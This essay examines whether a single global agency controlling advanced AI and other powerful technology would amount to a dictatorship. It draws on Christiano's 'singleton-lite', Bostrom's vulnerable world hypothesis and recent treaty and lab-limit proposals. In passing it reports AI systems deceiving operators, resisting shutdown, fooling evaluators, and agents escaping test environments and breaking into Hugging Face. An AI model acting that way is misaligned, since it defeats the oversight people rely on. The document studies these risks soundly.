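# Would a global monopoly on powerful technology be a dictatorship?

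## What is the dispute about?

A technology monopoly is sole control over access to a class of technology. States come close to holding one over nuclear weapons. Some people fear that a future invention, most often advanced artificial intelligence (AI), could wreck civilisation. They have imagined a much broader monopoly, in which a single agency would decide who may build or use powerful technology anywhere in the world. Critics call that a global dictatorship. Defenders answer that every government claims a monopoly on force within its borders, yet few people call every government a dictatorship.

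### The exchange of 2016

*Handling destructive technology* (2016), an essay by Paul Christiano, considers the objection that making AI safe only delays the inevitable. Even if researchers succeed, people will go on inventing things, one of those inventions may be just as dangerous, and humanity will still need some way to coordinate against it worldwide. Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people want, conceded that the work only buys time but thought it valuable anyway. His later essay *Surveil things, not people* (2018) describes the underlying fear that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a closely related idea the vulnerable world hypothesis.

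Readers of the roundup wondered what it would take for humanity to get its house in order before dangerous AI arrives. One objected that institutions that restrain humans might fail against a superhuman machine, just as a family's orderly house would not stay that way once Magneto, the comic-book villain, moved in. The reply was that if the house were truly in order, nobody would get as far as building the machine. A further objection was that stopping everybody looked basically impossible unless AI itself did very intrusive work everywhere.

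Christiano disputed that claim of impossibility with a thought experiment. He wrote under *Recent AI control posts* that it is easy to imagine a world like ours in which "a single decision-making agency" has exclusive access to post-1950 technology. He called the agency a singleton-lite and compared its position to a modern state's effective monopoly on violence. The agency controls all the powerful computers, so nobody else can run an AI. It also controls semiconductor manufacturing, so nobody else can build such computers, and it controls advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis, so nobody else can set up a semiconductor plant. It has to defend its factories and data centres and use force against anyone who starts a parallel industry. But a parallel industry needs a great many people, so the police would only have to watch for groups of hundreds of criminals working together, which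 they already do. Christiano also considered letting people keep their computers and watching everyone closely, but he thought this was a worse way to prevent harm.

One commenter called the idea "a dystopic nightmare" and wrote, "I'll take destruction by AI over that, please." The commenter was serious, and added that not even existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) could justify denying people basic liberties. The respondent asked how, from the perspective of liberty, such a monopoly differs from state control of nuclear weapons. The respondent also explained that the date was only an analogy, since nobody will take the world back to 1950, but a future agency might control, say, everything invented after 2040.

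Critics mostly ignored that explanation. One listed what people would lose if they gave up post-1950 technology: the internet, modern transport and logistics, automated farming, and nearly all of modern medicine. An agency founded in 2040 would let people keep all of this, along with everything else they had in 2039. But someone who accepted the same bargain in 1935 would have deprived their grandchildren of everything on the list, while giving up nothing they owned themselves. One of the agency's defenders more or less granted this, remarking that arguing over giant computers and arguing over any computer seemed to be the same discussion, sixty years apart.

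The argument then turned to names. A critic asked whether the singleton-lite would be one human or a group, how it would change over time given that power corrupts, and whether people should not call it a "global dictatorship enforcing its monopoly on high technology". Christiano did not see why it would be a dictatorship any more than any government is. Two questions came back:

- By what mechanism could anyone remove the agency from power and dismantle it? In democracies governments come and go, and voters can change constitutions and even European Union treaties.
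- What would counterbalance the agency's reach, once it alone had high technology and the rest of the world did not?

Nobody in the thread answered either one. The discussion became more heated when another comment brought up absolute authoritarian control, the early Soviet Union and revolutionary China, and it more or less broke down. Christiano said afterwards that he had written "we can imagine X", not that we should strive to create X. He also said that "dictatorship", "autocracy" and "authoritarian" have actual meanings, which need not apply here, since a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship.

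The reminder about imagining is fair. Christiano set out to show that people could prevent dangerous AI without using AI to watch everyone, and he expressed a preference only between two ways of preventing it. He also doubted that anyone could run a stable singleton-lite without significant progress on making AI safe. His point about words is harder to assess, because he described what the agency controls but not who appoints it, who can dismiss it or which court can overrule it. Those facts separate an elected government from a dictatorship, so his description supports neither the critics' claim that the agency is a dictatorship nor his own comparison with ordinary governments.

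### What "control" meant, and why AI might be unsafe

The "AI control" in Christiano's title refers to the problem of ensuring that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the field's vocabulary. It does not refer to an agency's control over who may own a computer. Christiano used the phrase this way in 2016. Most researchers now call the problem alignment, and Christiano renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment within the next two years. The terms were already easy to confuse in 2016, and five days after the essay on destructive technology he published a note called *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016). Since then "control" has acquired a narrower technical sense. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and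 colleagues (2026) call a system aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend, and note that developers might still control a system that fails this test if their safety measures are strong enough.

A modern AI could pursue the wrong goal because its behaviour comes from automated training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. These weights determine how the system behaves. As a result, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can set a goal by editing the weights by hand or say with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training.

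*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it more accurate. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and headed for the old spot.

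This is harmless in a game. The fear is about systems that act on a mistaken goal and are capable enough to deceive their operators or resist shutdown to keep pursuing it. In this dispute, unsafe AI means AI that could cause a catastrophe because its makers cannot reliably make it do what they intend. The extreme case is superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

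Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence is weak mostly because the test conditions were artificial, and the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Someone who wants firm proof before accepting any controlling agency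 may therefore be asking for proof that cannot arrive before the disaster. A defender of such an agency, however, is asking the world for an enormous concession on thin evidence.

Sole control looks practicable mainly because of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that data and algorithms may change from one AI system to the next, but every system needs computing power, and inspectors can find large stocks of chips because they are physical objects. One of the commenters in 2016 had already objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons would fail if anyone with ordinary programming tools could create a powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips,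 and propose lowering the legal limit on computing power over time to compensate.

### Singletons, democratic and otherwise

Christiano took half of his label from Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

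The definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce, if the code coordinates behaviour tightly enough. A singleton can contain people with wildly different aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Proving that an agency is a singleton therefore proves that no higher power exists, but not who runs the agency or whether it is a dictatorship.

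It does sharpen the first of the two unanswered questions, in which the critic asked how anyone could remove the agency from power *and* dismantle it. In a democratic world republic, voters could replace the officials at every election, but abolishing the republic would be harder. By definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its existence, including a movement to break it up. The republic might dissolve itself if its citizens voted for that, but they would be relying on its willingness to do so. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and that future security technology might make it "perpetually stable".

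A singleton-lite may not be any safer than a full singleton. Christiano gave his agency a narrower job: it guards a class of technology, using whatever force that requires, and he did not mention taxes or territory. But an agency with a narrow job can still have enormous power, as an army with today's equipment would in a world that had nothing newer than 1949. If nobody could resist the agency, it would have the first of Bostrom's powers even if nobody had meant to grant it, and "lite" would describe only its instructions. The critic's question about counterbalance is about this gap between the agency's limited instructions and its strength.

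### Three arrangements that the quarrel runs together

Much of the heated argument in 2016 arose because people were picturing different institutions. Christiano gave his agency exclusive access to technology, but a few sentences later he described a world where no humans have powerful computers. Someone else in the thread under *Recent AI control posts* assumed that companies and research labs would keep using powerful computers under regulation, if they could show that they weren't building AI. A critic pictured every transistor locked in a government building, with a caste of high priests tending the machines. Each of these descriptions fits one of three different arrangements, and people have since seriously proposed all three.

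**The agency alone uses the technology.** In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work from one of the most secure facilities on Earth, and its member states would share the benefits. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or a trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), says such a body would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. This arrangement is the closest to Christiano's sketch. It is also the one where it is hardest to see what would counterbalance the agency, because nobody else would have the same capability.

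**The agency licenses others.** Companies, universities and governments own the machines and do the work, and the agency's power lies in its right to refuse or withdraw permission. The model in the thread was civilian nuclear energy, where operators run power stations under regulation. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt to AI development, include a licensing tier in their draft treaty. Anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and would be monitored. A licensing body can be petty, slow or corrupt, and it can deny its enemies permits, but it does not automatically have better technology than the people it regulates.

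**The agency enforces a ban that also binds itself.** The draft treaty forbids everyone from starting new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues chose. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its governing council, but neither could train a model beyond the limit. The Future of Life Institute's statement also calls for a prohibition, though only on superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Its early backers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The enforcers of such a ban gain inspectors and a reason to use them, but no secret AI. They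 also keep the armies and sanctions they already had, which are substantial for the United States and China.

In practice, the boundaries between these arrangements are not fixed. The draft treaty bans the largest projects, licenses medium-sized ones, and leaves small ones alone. Scher and colleagues list the creation of a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. A prohibition on everyone might then give way to something much like MAGIC, depending on who else could train advanced models.

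The nuclear comparison contains the same mixture. A few states have the bomb and try to deny it to the rest, which resembles sole use by a small club, while power companies run reactors under licence. When a defender asks what distinguishes a singleton-lite from nuclear controls, the answer depends on whether the listener is thinking of weapons or power stations. The 2016 defence drew on both. The question about liberty concerned state control of weapons, while the picture of regulated companies and labs came from civilian power stations. Lumifer, a participant in the thread, objected that the controls had failed to stop North Korea. The reply was that they had stopped most countries.

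Each side's arguments were therefore strongest against a version of the monopoly that the other side was not quite defending. Asking what could counterbalance the agency is a stronger objection to letting only the agency use the technology than to a ban that the enforcers must also obey. The claim that the agency would be "no more a dictatorship than any government" is most plausible if the agency is a licensing office. The question of removal applies to all three arrangements.

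Some questions would have remained even with a better definition of the agency and more goodwill in the thread. One is whether dangerous technologies need a single controller, or whether several rival powers watching one another would do as well. Another is what makes a government a dictatorship, and which of those features a controlling agency would have. States and companies have held real technology monopolies, so there is a record of what they did with them and how long they kept them. A third question is whether anyone could stop an agency that alone held the decisive technology, and whether courts, treaties or rival inspectors could hold it to account before it needed stopping. Ordinary people would lose some freedoms under any of the three arrangements, perhaps anywhere from a few to a great many. The last question is whether it is as easy as the commenter who preferred destruction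 by AI thought to weigh all this against the danger the agency is meant to prevent.

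## Does safety require a single controller?

In his essay on destructive technology, Christiano granted that safe AI would only postpone the need for worldwide coordination. He did not argue for a single controller, but others could argue for one from this premise, since an agency able to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a ruinous invention looks like the obvious coordinator. They would still have to show that such an invention is likely and that nothing weaker than one agency could contain it.

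Three years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom took up both points, but he went much further on the danger than on the agency.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and others have been grey, for inventions that were moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck rather than care. People also can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

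Bostrom's example of luck is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could have persuaded them only by explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Confiscating the materials would have meant removing the glass from everyone's windows. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, they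 fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chose a threshold below extinction but high enough that people who dislike surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them to avoid such a disaster.

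The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States can't reliably prevent an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve worldwide coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
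- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A black ball could do its damage in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one.

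| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment turns the planet into "strange matter" | People who are careful and well coordinated | They judge the technology worth using and have missed a hidden risk |
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Individuals and small groups | A few people want destruction, and the means are easy to get |
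| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | States and other powerful actors | Each of them gains by acting before its rivals |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Huge numbers of ordinary people and firms | Each gains a little from an act that is ruinous in total |

The easier a technology makes it to cause harm, the less harm it has to do to count as Type 1. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device in a year. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

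The Cold War came close to Type 2a. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side fired first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war. For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an act that saves anyone who does it a small share of their income but wrecks civilisation if half of humanity does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many.

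Type 0 is the only type in which nobody behaves badly. Bostrom illustrates it with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists had begun calculating whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

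Bostrom mentions AI only briefly when discussing these types, as a possible source of Type 2a, and the AI companies' recent conduct fits that description. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". A company that believes this but slows down alone risks losing the lead to a less worried rival.

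But unsafe AI could also be Type 0, if every developer agreed that a system was safe and they were all wrong. It would be Type 1 if anyone could run a sufficiently dangerous model on ordinary equipment. It could be Type 2b if firms and governments each let machines make a few more decisions until people no longer controlled the result. A controller that ended the race between companies would address only one of these types.

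### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom looks for general remedies that would work whatever the next dangerous technology turned out to be. Halting all technological progress is not a viable one, because it would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Governments could still discourage particular lines of research. Bostrom's example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs much easier to build.

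Changing people's motives so that half as many are destructive would remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose that a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Nobody knows in advance whether the true number is a million, ten million or everyone alive, so nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people is a change of only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2). If the uncertainty spans three to six steps, this removes about 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which matches Bostrom's figures.

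Measures short of a single controller work only against some threats. Secrecy can't stop other people from discovering the same thing independently, and deterrence doesn't work on someone who is willing to die. Restricting access to materials works well when they are scarce, but it would be useless against a bomb made of glass and batteries. Bostrom suggests that access to DNA synthesis machines could be limited by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine.

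That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. Policing deals with Type 1, where the danger comes from individuals. Governance deals with Types 2a and 2b, where states or their citizens gain from harmful actions. Some threats require both. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Better policing alone might make Type 2a worse, since the bloodiest wars have been between states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

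Bostrom argues against waiting until a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, comes into view. He points out that both superpowers accepted that the threat of nuclear war was real, yet managed only limited disarmament in several decades, and a new weapon might leave only days to act. He therefore considers building the machinery for global control in advance without fully using it, but admits that this could itself make oppression more likely.

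Policing and governance do not specifically address Type 0 vulnerabilities, because Bostrom defines these as cases where even well-coordinated people would go ahead. He claims only that his two remedies would stabilise "most vulnerabilities". This gap matters a great deal for AI. A single controller with no rivals could test a system for longer than a company in a race, which would help. But if it made a mistake like the one about lithium, nobody outside would have the equipment to repeat the work and catch it.

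Bostrom says he leaves most of the downsides aside because they are already well known, though he lists several near the end. A world government would be a "single point of failure", and if a pernicious ideology captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides. He claims that the hypothesis adds a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

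Bostrom also doesn't show that the world needs one agency. He wants a reliable ability to solve the few coordination problems where failure means devastation. A treaty might provide that ability if enough states enforced it reliably. One superpower might also provide it if it were strong enough to impose its scheme on everyone else in an emergency, and Bostrom accepts that this would "theoretically be satisfactory" as far as the hypothesis goes. His argument gives no reason to prefer one of these arrangements to the other, although life under them would certainly differ.

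### What the argument takes for granted

A controlling agency would have more destructive power than anyone else in the world. It would have no equal to fear, which would remove the incentive to strike first that Bostrom describes in Type 2a. Ambition and quarrels inside the agency over who runs it would remain.

Bostrom's assumptions about human nature also apply to the controller's staff. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Even at one in a million, an agency that hired 200,000 people at random would have nearly a one in five chance of employing at least one such person. Careful screening would lower the odds, but the job would also attract people who want to rule the world, and they are probably harder to screen out than people who want to end it.

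In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson objected to leaving aside the downsides of more governance. Scholars have written a vast amount about the advantages and problems of governance, and he thought anyone extending this work into the future should look for unfamiliar dangers as well as unfamiliar benefits.

Hanson also doubted the common claim among technologists at the time that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage. Nobody had shown Hanson data with this trend for guns, germs, hacking or financial crashes. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for the trend using an index of weapon lethality. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader replied that people who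 steal weapons don't pay for them.

This is good evidence against a steady slide into fragility, at least up to 2018. It is weaker evidence against the urn, since a chart of weapons drawn in 1932 would not have predicted the atomic bomb. AI agents have not clearly made the world more fragile since then. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI is one of the best-funded companies in the world and the break-in was an accident, so it doesn't show that a small organisation could do the same on purpose.

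Hanson's other worry was that "bad cases make bad law". People who reason from unlikely disasters may choose poor policies for ordinary times, and they have no obvious way to weigh an extreme scenario that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. This seems the more serious objection, because permanent worldwide tyranny is also an extreme scenario. Anyone who counts the chance of a black ball in favour of a controller also has to count the chance that somebody captures the controller against it, and nobody has a credible figure for either.

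In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts most of Bostrom's framework but questions whether the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to destroy civilisation, stays the same size while governments build their defences. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, the heroine of Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who loses faith in humanity after watching Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism would enlarge this group and worsen Type 1 and 2a vulnerabilities. Governments might then respond with more surveillance.

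This attractive idea has little support beyond the novel and a general literature on totalitarian movements. Ćirković doesn't estimate how many people repression radicalises this way, and the arithmetic about motives weakens his argument. If halving the residual removes only a twentieth to a tenth of the risk, doubling it adds no more than about that. A government would have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times before this effect alone outweighed the benefit of effective policing, though even a small increase might matter if the policing worked badly.

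Ćirković also questions whether people must draw from the urn blind. A good mechanic can repair a car without replacing every part, thanks to a mental map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. Researchers could likewise map possible technologies and their connections, find the dangerous regions in advance, and avoid them. With a useful map, the controller could guard a few regions and ignore everything else. But the map would also guide anyone looking for a weapon, which is Szilard's problem again, and somebody would still have to keep people out of the dangerous regions. Ćirković concedes in a note that intensive surveillance might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

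### Proposals for one controller

People who want central control of AI disagree about who should hold it, and their proposals protect against different things.

**An international project.** MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the clearest case of an agency that alone uses the technology. American officials proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. Bostrom's remedy for a dangerous race similarly allows the governing institution to keep its own nuclear weapons as a buffer against anyone who broke the rules. If every major power joined, MAGIC would end the race between them and protect against Type 1 for as long as dangerous AI required large stocks of chips. It would not stop firms from relying too heavily on any AI it shared, and it would concentrate the risk of an honest mistake in one place.

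In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The body would be weaker than MAGIC and more like a licensing office, because companies would keep their models and engineers. It could interrupt a race only if governments gave it power over companies that did not want to slow down.

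*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one version of a national project, in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of its development worldwide. This is Bostrom's dominant superpower, with the United States in that role. The project ends competition among domestic companies as soon as it starts. But the race between countries continues, probably faster, until one of them wins, so the project protects against Type 2a only after the period when that danger is greatest. Public ownership of the AI companies has the same limit. Voters might gain some say over the managers, but the managers of a publicly owned laboratory can fear a foreign rival as much as those of a private one.

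Barnett and Scher preferred an internationally coordinated halt, which would bind governments too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what one might look like. Of all these proposals, a halt does the most about Type 0, because a hidden flaw can't hurt anyone if nobody builds the system. It also addresses the race directly, since the United States and China would give up the same thing and could check on each other. It is weaker against Type 1. Better algorithms need fewer chips, so a limit that stops large companies today may miss small groups later. A ban on new training runs also doesn't stop people from using the models they already have, so they could continue to slowly surrender their judgement to those models.

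If the main fear is a race to develop the technology, a ban addresses most of the reasons for wanting a single controller. It also avoids creating the most frightening kind of controller, because a central body can set rules without running a central laboratory.

### Keeping several centres of power

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that Western countries should not merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China and would put an enormous amount of power in one place. With several projects, each project's leaders have competitors who can expose them or offer the public something better.

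Competitors are useful against a would-be tyrant and may be useful against Type 0, since a second team can find the first team's error. They are a poor defence against Type 2a, which competition between them causes. The choice between one project and several therefore depends on whether disaster is more likely to come from rivals who cut corners or from a winner who can't be challenged.

The Cold War is the usual example of rival powers keeping each other in check. Once each side could retaliate after any attack, neither had much to gain by striking first, and this restraint didn't depend on a world authority. Barnett and Scher describe a possible AI counterpart in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. But the nuclear balance depended on submarines that were hard to find, and nobody knows whether AI has an equivalent. Some scholars also think the world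 needed a good deal of luck to survive the Cold War.

Defensive technology offers another way to improve safety without central control. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software all make attacks less damaging. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the threats they counter or soon after. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, based a political programme on a similar preference in *My techno-optimism* (2023).

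This approach is best suited to Type 1, provided that defence is cheap enough to spread widely. It can also make a first strike less tempting. It does little about Type 2b and can't stop a weapon for which no defence exists, which is why Bostrom regards it as a way to gain time. That time may be short. In September 2026 OpenAI used the phrase "defenders window", which it credited to its president, Greg Brockman, for the limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. In the same post, OpenAI warned that dangerous capabilities would not stay inside a few laboratories, and that openly available models would increasingly approach that month's frontier.

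### Limits agreed among rivals

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed an arrangement between open competition and a common authority. AI labs would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was describing Bostrom's Type 2a from its own experience.

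OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also gives a reason to have several labs, which is that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman had warned in August that a handful of companies or people could control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His own company would presumably be among them. This doesn't make his worry insincere, but "several centres of power" can mean five companies in one country.

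Any agreed limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers look at the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

loss = −(average of ln *p*), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Better models score lower. The measure applies to the raw model after pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

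A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's published perplexity scores differ little between the two models, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement came after pretraining. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

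Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to stop, using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of abilities rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov was unsure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would have every reason to put their effort into methods it didn't restrict.

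Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that the score misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could game it easily, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pachocki had proposed combining the score with other measurements, so the two companies are closer than these objections suggest. They had also shown each other commercially sensitive numbers, which rivals in a pure race would not do.

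Even with a good measure, limits would still have to be enforced. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The voluntary accord that the American government had brokered two months earlier was not much stronger. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

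Limits of this kind could ease a race among the companies that sign, and would give each one more time to look for hidden flaws. But if every signatory trusted the same faulty safety test, they would all go past the limit together. The limits would not restrain a developer who had not signed, or someone who downloaded a capable model and removed its safeguards. People could also gradually hand over their judgement to models that stay below any limit.

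The companies may not even be free to agree to a slowdown. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers' claims are unproven, but a joint slowdown would require companies to act together for the public's sake, and antitrust law exists to protect the public from companies that act together.

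A government could remove the difficulty by granting an exemption or writing the limits into law. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days after the suit, calls for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared reporting of incidents, with the United States in the lead. Several governments would then share the power to decide when a company must stop. Companies in countries that had not joined could carry on unless the participating countries were prepared to force them to stop.

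## Would the agency be a dictatorship, or only another government?

Governments routinely force companies to stop doing dangerous things, and people don't usually call that dictatorship. Christiano had something like this in mind in 2016 when he said that his imagined agency would be no more a dictatorship than any government. Whether he was right depends on what a dictatorship is, which political theorists have defined in several ways.

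### A monopoly on force

The idea of the state as a monopoly on violence comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that the state can be defined only by its means, not by its aims. He defined it as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. By "legitimate" he meant only that people consider the force legitimate, whether out of tradition, devotion to a remarkable leader, or belief in the law.

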